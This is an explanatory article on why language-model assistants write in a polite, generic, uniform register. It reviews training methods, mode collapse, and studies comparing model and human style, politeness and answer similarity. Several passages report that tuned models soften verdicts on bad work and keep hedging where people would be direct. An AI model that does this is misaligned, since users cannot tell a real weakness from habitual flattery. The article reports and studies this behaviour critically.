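# Why language-model assistants sound polite and generic, and whether reward models can change it

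## What the complaint is and how assistant models are trained

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time by picking a likely next piece given everything that came before. A company first trains the model on a very large amount of text, then trains it again to answer people's requests. The resulting assistants have a recognisable default style that is courteous, rather formal and full of explanation. Linguists use the word register for the variety of language that suits a situation, such as casual chat or a business letter, so this default style can be called the assistant register. Many users find it bland. Researchers have tried to work out where it comes from and, more recently, to train models to write differently.

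In a small trial in October 2026, Mikah Sargent, who hosts the podcast *Hands-On AI*, opened five new ChatGPT chats and asked in each for a short text to a friend, Sam, cancelling dinner that night. He did not use his saved memories or custom instructions. According to TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), all five replies apologised and cancelled. Three contained the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two were identical to each other. None gave Sam a reason or proposed another day.

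The trial was informal and is weak evidence. Sargent used one model (GPT-6) and one prompt, TWiT labels the write-up as AI-generated and human-reviewed, and five chats cannot show why the replies came out alike. Sargent also hadn't given a reason or a day, so it was sensible for the replies to leave them out. When he added that work had run late, that Thursday was an option and that he wanted something casual and warm, all three new replies gave the reason and offered Thursday. He then pasted in two made-up texts in a clipped style, and the next three replies used similar shorthand, though two of them were again identical.

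The usual explanation for results like these is that developers reward a model for being helpful and agreeable and, more recently, for getting checkable problems right, but never for sounding like any particular person, so it settles into a bland register that suits everyone passably. In *Echo-N1*, a report on a companion chatbot trained to sound human and empathetic, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) begin by complaining that the field spent a year perfecting training for mathematics and code while "completely sidestepping" "subjective, emotionally grounded, personality-sensitive conversation". Their abstract criticises the neglect of this kind of conversation and doesn't mention politeness or blandness. They come closer to the popular complaint later, when they write that most models are optimised for helpfulness and harmlessness rather than humanlike expression.

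### Four properties that the complaint runs together

"Bland" covers at least four different things. The first is politeness, meaning apologies, thanks and softened refusals. The second is genericness, meaning that little in a reply depends on the person it addresses. The third is uniformity, which can only be seen across several replies. It is high when asking again, or asking a different model, produces much the same text. The fourth is distance from human speech, or how far the wording departs from what people write in the same situation. Judging it requires human writing for comparison.

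An invented example shows how these qualities can occur separately. Suppose Sam and a friend planned to get ramen tonight, but the friend is stuck at work with auditors from Leeds. "Can't do tonight" is curt and generic, and people send it every day. "Dear Sam, I regret that the auditors from Leeds oblige me to forgo our ramen this evening" is polite and quite specific, but no friend would text it. "ugh sorry sam, leeds auditors STILL here. ramen thurs?" is polite, specific and human. If a model wrote to everyone in this last voice and changed only the excuse, each message would seem fine on its own, but together they would look as alike as Sargent's five apologies.

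Something close to this happened in the last round of Sargent's trial. The sample texts made the replies more casual and the added details made them less generic, but two of the three still matched word for word. Users also sometimes want uniform answers, as when Sargent asked five more chats for the capital of Australia and got Canberra every time.

An explanation for one property may not explain the others. If a company trains its model to be courteous, that explains why the model apologized to Sam, but it doesn't alone explain why the model gave the same apology twice.

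### What developers reward at each stage

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text. Developers show it the beginning of a document (a news article, a piece of code, a quarrel on a web forum) and adjust it so that the words that came next become more probable. Only accurate prediction is rewarded, so correctly predicting rude words in a rude document counts as a success. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting a forum discussion well means simulating the people in it, including their writing styles and personality traits. A base model therefore gets plenty of practice at writing like particular people. This stage doesn't take into account whether the text would help someone with a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) observes that predicting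 the next word of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Putting sample conversations before the user's question can turn a base model into a rough assistant without further training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, which two of them had written ad hoc. The assistant in those conversations is "always polite, helpful, and accurate", and the model continued in the same style. They also showed that they could make the effect permanent by training a copy of the model to predict text as the original did with the conversations in its prompt. The politeness was already in the sample conversations, before human raters had scored any responses.

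Post-training is all training after the base model. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and used them to tune GPT-3, the company's base model at the time. Their data for this step included about 13,000 prompts from customers and the contractors themselves. As before, training makes the words in the examples more probable. It gives no credit for an equally good answer unless someone also wrote that one down. The contractors were mostly answering strangers, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a labeler who has only read a prompt may misjudge what its author intended. Such a labeler also has no particular person like Sam in mind, so the examples are unlikely to be full of personal detail.

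Next comes preference tuning, which replaces examples with comparisons. In the version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the labelers saw between four and nine replies to the same prompt and ranked them. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model, a second model whose output is a single number for any prompt and reply. They fitted it so that the gap between two scores predicts the labelers' choice:

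$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of one point means roughly a 73 per cent chance that a labeler picks the higher-scored reply. These labelers agreed with one another about as often (72.6 per cent), so a single score leaves out a good deal of personal taste.

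The assistant then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant towards higher scores. Leaving aside a term that some of their models add to preserve older skills, the quantity it maximises for a reply $y$ is

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The subtracted part is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point; $\beta$ sets how strongly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

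The score judges one reply to one prompt, so it doesn't penalise repetition across users. If a thousand people ask for a text cancelling dinner and all get the same good apology, each copy scores equally well. Only the KL penalty counters this, and it preserves at most the variety the fine-tuned model had. Chat also made up only 8.4 per cent of the customer prompts used for the reward model, compared with 45.6 per cent for generating text to order.

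Raters did consider manner, though. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, labelers marked whether a reply was inappropriate for a customer assistant and whether it expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. These marks were used for evaluation, while the reward model learned from the rankings. Still, they show what kind of speaker the researchers had in mind, and labelers judged the tuned models more suitable as customer assistants than GPT-3. The tuned models also sometimes gave "long hedging answers to simple questions", which the researchers list among the mistakes.

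*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reproduces more explicit rules, for volunteers who wrote and ranked answers for an open dataset. Whoever plays the assistant must remain polite even to a rude user, be friendly and approachable, keep style and tone consistent, and avoid typos unless the user requests them. When a user asks for an opinion, the assistant must offer at least two common viewpoints without endorsing either. Volunteers who write the user's messages should instead vary their phrasing and politeness. Those who rank replies should put accuracy and helpfulness first, but should also penalise missing caveats and poor capitalisation, so the lower-case message about the Leeds auditors would lose marks.

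Neglect is therefore a doubtful explanation for politeness, which people requested in writing. *OpenAssistant Conversations* documents only one volunteer dataset, and a commercial laboratory's instructions may differ. But together with the fourteen scripted conversations of 2021, it suggests that these projects specified courtesy and training produced it. Neglect is a more plausible explanation for genericness and distance from human speech, since nobody in these projects checked whether a reply sounded like one particular person writing to another.

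Companies have also begun to deliberately train traits and a manner of speaking into their models. The researcher Nathan Lambert describes this "character training" in *Lecture 13* of a course on post-training. Anthropic added such a step with Claude 3 in 2024. In Anthropic's version, the model invents questions relevant to a desired trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they show the trait. Developers also filter the training text for tics, such as replies that begin with "Certainly". Lambert adds that little of this work was public as of mid-2026, so its effects are hard to judge from outside. Still, it shows that some training does reward manner. But the aim is one stable persona across all conversations, and a company could fully achieve that while its users still got replies that resemble one another.

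The other recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model works on problems in mathematics or code, and a program checks whether the number is right or the code passes its tests. Developers combine this with a chain of thought, which is working that the model writes out before its answer. A model trained to do this is called a reasoning model. In the basic form of RLVR, the program checks only the final result, so the style of a correct solution doesn't affect its reward. The method can't be used for a text to Sam, because no program can mark it right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues start their project from this contrast between a proof, which has a ground truth, and a reply, which one user may find warm and another intrusive.

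If the checker ignores tone, however, the model might simply keep the tone it had rather than become blander. Work on reasoning could also take effort away from prose, since a company has only so much. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the writing in GPT-5.2, "I think we just screwed that up", and explained that most of the work had gone into reasoning, coding and engineering, according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. He was talking about the quality of the writing and did not mention politeness.

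### Where the idea of mode collapse came from

The part of the complaint about uniformity has its own name and a slightly awkward history. Mode collapse was originally a fault of image generators that got stuck on a few kinds of picture. For language models it means a loss of variety among the answers to a prompt after post-training, and the term caught on through a forum post of November 2022 by a researcher who writes as janus, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). (Conjecture is the AI safety company where janus then worked.)

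The post compared the GPT-3 base model with a tuned version, text-davinci-002. Asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model repeatedly answered that there is no one answer to this question, often giving the next word a probability above 99 per cent. When janus rewrote part of a reply by hand and let the model continue, it tended to return to the same closing sentence. Asked for a random number up to 100, the tuned model strongly favoured 97, while the base model spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities of possible next words more even, made little difference at first and then produced gibberish.

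janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title. After several sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, janus changed the title and added a correction at the top, but kept the observations. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the training as supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that had scored highly. OpenAI did use RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported early experiments in which the supervised model showed more mode collapse than the RLHF model.

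The term "mode collapse" has stayed in use since the mistake was corrected. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, still describes the problem as a side effect of preference learning, in which outputs "start to sound the same", but also lists instruction-tuning as a possible cause. The correction doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause either. text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate outputs selected using human ratings, and those outputs came from earlier models whose own training OpenAI had not fully described.

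## How assistant models' language differs from people's

The observations that gave mode collapse its name came from one person typing prompts and reading the model's responses. A careful reader can notice a repeated closing sentence, but judging how much a model's language differs from people's in general requires a lot of human text from the same situations and a consistent method for comparing it with the model's. Linguists had developed such a method long before chatbots existed.

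### Biber's method

A 1988 study by the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar across 23 registers. The features include past-tense verbs, second-person pronouns and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness"). A single count means little, but features tend to be common or rare together. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gives storytelling as an example. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are common in fiction and rare in legal contracts, so a text with few of either is probably not a story.

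Biber looked for such groups with factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding measurements that vary together, and reduced the 67 counts to six dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its counts. The dimension most relevant to the complaint about assistants runs from "involved" to "informational" language. Involved language, such as conversation between friends, often uses "you", present-tense verbs, short words and verbs such as "assume" and "believe". Informational language packs its content into nouns. Neither end is better, and a text sounds wrong only when its score doesn't suit the occasion.

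### Base and tuned versions of the same model

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues used Biber's features to compare people's writing with that of six models. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, scripts and podcast transcripts. Each model read the first passage and was asked to write the next 500 words in the same style, tone and diction. The researchers then compared the result with the second passage, the human author's own continuation. They dropped every text on which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290. They also built a second collection of 9,615 texts from a standard corpus of American English to check whether the results held there too.

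Even with 500 words of the target style in its prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still wrote in its own way. It used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. These are "-ing" phrases attached to a sentence, like the two in its description of a fight, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as people and joined phrases with words like "and" 1.9 times as often. It used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 150 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues point out that the model used such words even in kinds of writing where people don't, and not only in fiction, where "tapestry" would be unremarkable.

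The most important comparison is between the base and "instruct" versions of Llama 3, because only the instruct versions had gone through post-training. The base versions used Biber's features at close to human rates, while the instruct versions had much the same noun-heavy style as GPT-4o. Across all the tuned models, participial clauses appeared at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at one and a half to two times. Size made little difference, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama had largely the same style as the 8-billion one.

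A classifier given only a text's feature counts correctly identified its source, either a person or one of the six models, 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, and it mistook only 4.2 per cent of the models' texts for human ones. A simpler classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, was about 75 per cent accurate at telling base Llama from people and well over 90 per cent accurate for the tuned models. More flexible classifiers did better on the base models. Base models' averages are close to people's, but their combinations of features still distinguish them from people.

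Both versions of Llama learned from the same original text, so dull training text can't explain the difference between them. Post-training must have introduced or at least amplified the style. We can't tell which part of post-training was responsible, because Reinhart and colleagues compared the models before and after the whole process, and companies don't document it well enough for outsiders to separate the effects of the example answers from those of the ratings.

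Milička and colleagues ran a similar continuation test on 16 models in English and Czech, with different settings and prompts. Most models moved the text towards the informational end of Biber's scale. Human authors also moved 1.5 points in that direction between one part of a text and the next, so part of any shift is what a human author would have done. Some models imitated the originals very closely. According to the summary in the same team's *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), base models generally did better than tuned ones, but each model had its own shifts and there was no single "AI language".

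### When the model has no sample to copy

Few users give an assistant 500 words in the style they want, as a continuation test does. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) argue that such a test mostly shows whether a model can continue a pattern. They instead described a situation and let the model infer the style. For a conversation, the prompt might give the speakers' ages and jobs, how they knew each other and what they talked about. They tested seven tuned open models on five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, short stories and BBC news.

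To turn 67 counts into one distance they used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Each text becomes a point in a space with 67 dimensions, so the human texts form one cloud of points and the model's texts another. Comparing only the centres of the clouds would flatter a model that hit the human average by writing the same middling text every time. The discrepancy compares pairs of texts instead. A similarity function $k$ gives a high score to two texts with nearly the same counts and a low score to two very different ones. With bars for averages over all pairs, the squared distance is

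$$\overline{k(\text{human}, \text{human})} + \overline{k(\text{model}, \text{model})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{human}, \text{model})}$$

If the model writes the same mixture of texts as people do, a pair with one text from each source is on average as similar as a pair from the same source, and the sum is close to zero. The sum grows when texts are more similar to others from their own source than to texts from the other source.

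Even two samples of human writing differ, so the researchers repeatedly drew pairs of human samples to measure by how much. The squared distance between them rarely exceeded about 0.0025. Every model was farther than that from human writing in every register. Giving the models up to three human examples usually helped only slightly, and none reached the human range. The Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus, a Swiss model, came closest in research papers and instructions.

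Conversation was among the hardest registers for the models. The distances there were many times the human baseline, and all seven models wrote dialogue that was less involved than real talk. This fits the popular complaint, but the setup may have exaggerated the difference. The human texts were transcripts of people chatting, whereas the prompt told the model to *write* a conversation, and a person given the same instruction would probably also produce something tidier than a transcript. The prompts also started the model's answer with "Certainly, here is my answer", which is unlike the start of a casual chat. Rewording the prompts changed the distances but not the ranking of the models.

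Nieth and colleagues also measured how much the features varied from text to text. In four of the five registers, the models' texts generally varied less than people's. In conversation, where the models sounded least human on the involved scale, their texts varied more than the human transcripts. All seven models had gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether tuning caused any of these differences.

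### A study that clears tuning of blame

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) compares the output of 17 models with a large sample of training text. Thirteen are existing models, and the other four are small ones that Mahapatra trained to test a remedy. The study counts 24 markers of style, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", and divides each model's rate for each marker by the rate in the sample. On average, the 13 existing models used "in conclusion" about 50 times as often as the sample did and bullet points about 31 times as often, but semicolons only 3 per cent as often.

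Four of the models came in both a base and a tuned version. The figures below are averages over the 24 markers, and a value of 1 means the same rate as the baseline.

| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The high p-values mean only that the test couldn't distinguish the difference from noise, so they don't support Mahapatra's conclusion that tuning doesn't make the style worse. Three of the four averages more than doubled, though the averages are noisy because one extreme ratio can dominate them. Tuned OLMo used headers about 2,100 times as often as its baseline, largely because headers almost never occur in the sample of text used for that model. Against the sample used for most of the other models, the same rate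 would be about two and a half times the baseline. Leaving out tuned OLMo lowers the study's headline average for headers from 169 times the baseline to about eight.

The baseline is a further problem. All 15 prompts asked for expository essays on subjects like remote work and renewable energy, while the baseline was a general mixture of documents. A student writing those essays would also use "in conclusion" more often than the average web page does. Mahapatra partly explains the style the same way, saying that people mostly ask assistants for exposition and that a model tends to continue a list once it has started one. This is plausible and would also apply to base models, but without human essays on the same subjects, there is no way to tell how much of the style it explains. Reinhart and colleagues had human text for the same spot in the same document, so their evidence on tuning is much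 stronger.

Still, the study gives reason not to treat the assistant register as one fixed set of habits. Words of apology occurred at half of one per cent of the baseline rate, although all five of Sargent's dinner cancellations included an apology. The models evidently apologised when the situation called for it, which an essay on cryptocurrency does not. Em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing, averaged only 18 per cent of the baseline rate. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports very different rates for individual models: 10.6 per thousand words for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Meta's Llama models. It attributes the contrast to RLHF, but those models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

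### Fewer short sentences and fewer names

Biber's features are fairly coarse. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) used a hand-built computer grammar of English that works out the full structure of each sentence. They gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. They grouped the models into base models from 2023 and tuned models, most of which were newer. They measured variety with an index that ecologists use to describe how many species live in a place and how evenly the animals are spread among them, treating each grammatical construction as a species.

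The journalists' writing barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Their sentence structures were more varied than any model's, and the tuned models' were less varied than the base models'. The tuned models' sentences were longer than the journalists' but easier to analyse with the grammar. The clearest difference was in the share of short sentences. In 2025, about 32 per cent of the journalists' sentences had 15 words or fewer, counting punctuation marks as words, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the base models and 1 to 4 per cent for the tuned models.

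The base and tuned models also differed in age, size and maker. A comparison of two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models suggests that these differences don't explain the whole gap. In the base model's text, 38 per cent of sentences were short, compared with 4 per cent in the later tuned model's. But the prompts differed even for this pair, because the base models simply continued the text, whereas the tuned ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences.

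The tuned models also tended to leave out names, dates and measurements, which is why people find their writing generic. Gude and colleagues suspect that this comes from training against factual errors. A headline and three words aren't enough to determine what a senator said. A base model will make up a quotation, which makes its text more like a reporter's, while a model that avoids unsupported details ends up vague. ChatGPT also lacked the facts to be specific when Sargent gave it no reason for cancelling dinner. Some genericness may therefore result from not inventing things, and rewarding models for sounding human could easily bring the inventions back.

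### Polite in the wrong way

Counts of nouns and participles don't measure politeness, so researchers often use a theory of it that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in the 1980s. The theory distinguishes positive politeness, which shows approval or interest ("I love what you did here"), from negative politeness, which keeps a respectful distance and avoids imposing on the listener by hedging, apologising or being indirect. Speakers can also hint at what they mean or say it bluntly.

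Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, tested people and models on social dilemmas in which someone asks a friend or expert what they thought of a poem or presentation. Each scenario gives the real opinion of the person answering, from zero to three hearts, and usually an aim: to be informative, to be kind, or both. In the first experiment, people and models chose from eight replies combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The larger models matched people's choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 for GPT-4o. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from 0.66 before tuning to 0.73 after. But where people's choices were spread over several replies, a model usually kept giving the same one. When the aim was purely to inform, models also sometimes softened the verdict on a bad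 performance, while people often just said it "was bad".

In the second experiment, 156 people and three tuned models wrote their own replies to the same scenarios. Zhao (2026), in a master's thesis with the same title, gives the fullest analysis. Both people and models used more positive politeness as the opinion improved. People also hedged less and were more direct, since praise needs no softening, but the models kept hedging. The difference was clearest when they were supposed to be informative about something good. For a poem worth two hearts out of three, one person wrote "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good", while a model said that it liked most of the poem but saw room for improvement in a few places.

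Assistants differ from people in the kind of courtesy they use, not just the amount. They use a distancing courtesy where people would switch to a warmer one. Zhao points out that a user who reads that an analysis "seems reasonably sound" can't tell whether it has a weakness or whether the assistant always talks like that.

The overall difference in strategies was small, however, and it depends on subjective labels. Two language models made the first round of labels and agreed exactly on only 39.8 per cent of them, so the researchers checked every label by hand. The human replies came from paid volunteers who imagined what a character would say, rather than from people comforting a real friend. Other volunteers chose between a human reply and a model's, and picked the model's 66 per cent of the time. The mix of politeness strategies hardly differed between the replies they chose and the ones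 they rejected, so the models' extra hedging doesn't seem to have affected their choices much.

### Adapting to the other speaker

People also adjust their language to whoever they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. They pick up the other person's words, match the length of their turns and come to use small words such as "the" and "but" in similar proportions. An assistant that uses the same register with everyone is probably bad at accommodation.

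Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested base and tuned versions of eight Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, 16 in total. They took existing dialogues from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations written for language learners, and had a model take over one of the two parts from the sixth turn onwards. They could then compare the model's lines with the original speaker's lines at the same points, and with random lines from other dialogues.

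Nearly all the models adapted more than the random lines did. Tuned models generally adapted less than base models, as the complaint would predict, but surprisingly this brought them closer to people in the everyday dialogues. About 76 per cent of the words in a human reply hadn't occurred in the turn just before, compared with 66 to 69 per cent for base models, which therefore echoed the other speaker more than a person would. The figure was 71 to 73 per cent for tuned Llama models and 76 per cent for the three larger tuned Gemma models, the same as for people.

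So tuning reduced the models' adaptation and, by this measure, made them more human. Reinhart and colleagues' results can be read as showing the opposite, that base models talk like people and tuning makes them less human, but the two findings are compatible because they concern different skills. A base model is trained to keep up the style of a long document, which helps it continue a magazine article. In a conversation, the same habit makes it copy its partner. People copy less because the other speaker has a different part to play. Blevins and colleagues suspect that models mimic because they learned to continue consistent documents, while people accommodate one another for social reasons.

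The results also depend on the measure and the setting. In the everyday dialogues, tuned models repeated names from the previous turn roughly three to five times as often as people did. In the radio interviews, the base models were the ones that differed from people, repeating names at about half the human rate or less. The tuned Gemma models echoed their partner's words less than people did in the interviews, so they do show the stiffness that users complain of, but only in that setting. Some apparent adaptation is also accidental. Base models used few quantifiers, words like "some" and "many", whatever the other speaker said. Most turns in the dialogues had none either, so the shared absence counted as a match.

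Each model played a character in a dialogue whose opening turns, written by people, included examples of how that character talked. A chat assistant talking with its own user starts without such examples, so it might well adapt less in practice than these results suggest.

### What the counts leave out

These measures don't capture much of what makes a person sound like a person. Biber's features don't distinguish "The auditors have won" from "The auditors have left", though only the first would make Sam smile. A model could match the human rate of every feature without ever being funny, and could match many of them while writing nonsense. One of Reinhart and colleagues' base models, which were close to human on average, wrote the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document. Mahapatra's remedy brought a small model's markers of style near the baseline, but it also made the model far worse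 at predicting ordinary text.

Bluntness is only a little easier to count. Zhao's scheme has a category for it, and Reinhart and colleagues noticed that models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. But a frequency table doesn't record who is talking to whom, and a bare "no" that is normal between old friends would be rude to a stranger.

Five studies of assistant models' language set or limited the length of the text, so none of them tested how much a model says when nobody sets a length. Biber's counts only become stable at around 400 words, so Nieth and colleagues asked for texts at least that long. Reinhart and colleagues asked for 500 words and Milička and colleagues for 5,000. Zhao and Hawkins told the models to be brief, and Blevins and colleagues cut replies off after about a sentence or two. One of Blevins and colleagues' examples still hints that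 tuned models may say more than base models. After a shop assistant points out the shelf with the medicine, the tuned Gemma model answers "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?", while the base model says "Thank you." The researchers chose the example to show that tuned models overuse words like "and".

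## How similar the answers are to one another

The complaint that "AI makes everything sound the same" can refer to three different comparisons. One person can put the same request to one model repeatedly, as Sargent did, and compare the replies. Someone can also compare replies to the same request from several companies' models. The third comparison is between texts that many people wrote themselves and then asked a model to polish, which may be more alike after polishing than before. Similarity in one comparison doesn't imply similarity in another. For example, each company's model could give the same reply every time, but a different reply from every other company's model.

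### Similarity as an angle

Nobody can compare hundreds of thousands of replies by hand, so most studies use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. Its developers train it to give texts with related meanings arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with arrows $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

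$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. Unrelated texts usually score not far above 0. The messages "can't do dinner tonight, sorry!" and "I regret that I must cancel our dinner this evening" should score high, because a search for one should find the other. That is useful for a search engine but a problem for a study of tone, because tone is almost the only difference between the two messages.

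### The same ideas from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this measure on a large scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as one for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of randomness.

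Each model's answers to the same request were very similar. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers was above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Two other models produced an identical nine-word motto, but this is less surprising because both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

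Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, however. Two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen in the atmosphere, even if two different people wrote them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore used answers shared by Jiang and colleagues to compare pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

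Jiang and colleagues described the answers to "Write a metaphor about time" as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each answer compared time to. In the answers from 43 of the original models, 90 per cent mentioned a river and only about 3 per cent weaving, and the other comparisons were scattered. Among 15 mostly newer models, 81 per cent of answers mentioned a river. So the answers didn't form two clusters, and they were if anything more concentrated on one idea than that description implied. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the answers look more alike than most topics would. When they asked for something more original, the most common idea's share of the answers with an identifiable idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the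 number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and might well do so as often as the models do. Neither team has a usable set of human answers to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models scored at least as well as people on creativity tests but gave much less varied answers as a group. The paper's own study covers 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It measures the distance between models from different companies as 1 minus their similarity. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models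 to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it barely changed, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

### Does a shared idea mean a shared tone?

None of these scores measures tone well. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers, once for similarity of meaning and once for similarity of form, which covered layout, sentence construction and register. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and at 0.14 with those for form, which is too low to distinguish from zero. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, answers to different requests had an average similarity of 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from two, so a model's habitual style had almost no effect on the score.

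Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 separate measures, using 30 answers from each model to each of 279 requests. For every measure they worked out three average distances: between answers to the same request from one model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), between answers to the same request from different models ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and between answers drawn at random from all models and requests ($D_{\text{random}}$). They combined these in one number:

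$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

If $N$ is 1, switching to another model changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. If $N$ is 0, two models' answers to the same request differ as much as random answers do.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random answers | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
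| Mix of emotions | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.797 |
| Exact wording | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues sum this up as models saying similar things in different words. The models' grammar was also fairly similar, but their layout and length were not. Two answers from the same model differed in length by 486 characters on average, and two from different models by 1,511.

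None of the measures in the list captures tone directly. The closest are the mix of emotions, which a classifier estimates over 28 categories, and the stock phrases that open and close an answer, such as "That's a great question" and "I hope this helps". Models seem to be similar in their mix of emotions but very different in their opening and closing phrases.

Part of that contrast comes from the formula. The emotion in a text depends heavily on the request, since a story about a funeral will contain sad words whoever writes it. Random answers therefore differ a lot in emotion, which raises $N$. A model that tends to begin with "Certainly!" probably does so for most requests. For a habit like that, answers from different models differ about as much as random answers do, so $N$ is near zero whenever the models' habits differ at all. Qiu and colleagues warn that random pairs are a poor upper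 limit for measures that don't depend on the request.

The raw distances are safer to rely on. In about 32 per cent of pairs from different models, one answer had a stock opening and the other didn't, compared with 7 per cent of pairs from the same model, so each model was more consistent with itself than with the others. The emotional mix also differed nearly twice as much between models as within one, although both distances were small compared with the variation between requests. Different models' answers to the same request therefore seem fairly similar in emotional tone, but that tone changes with the request.

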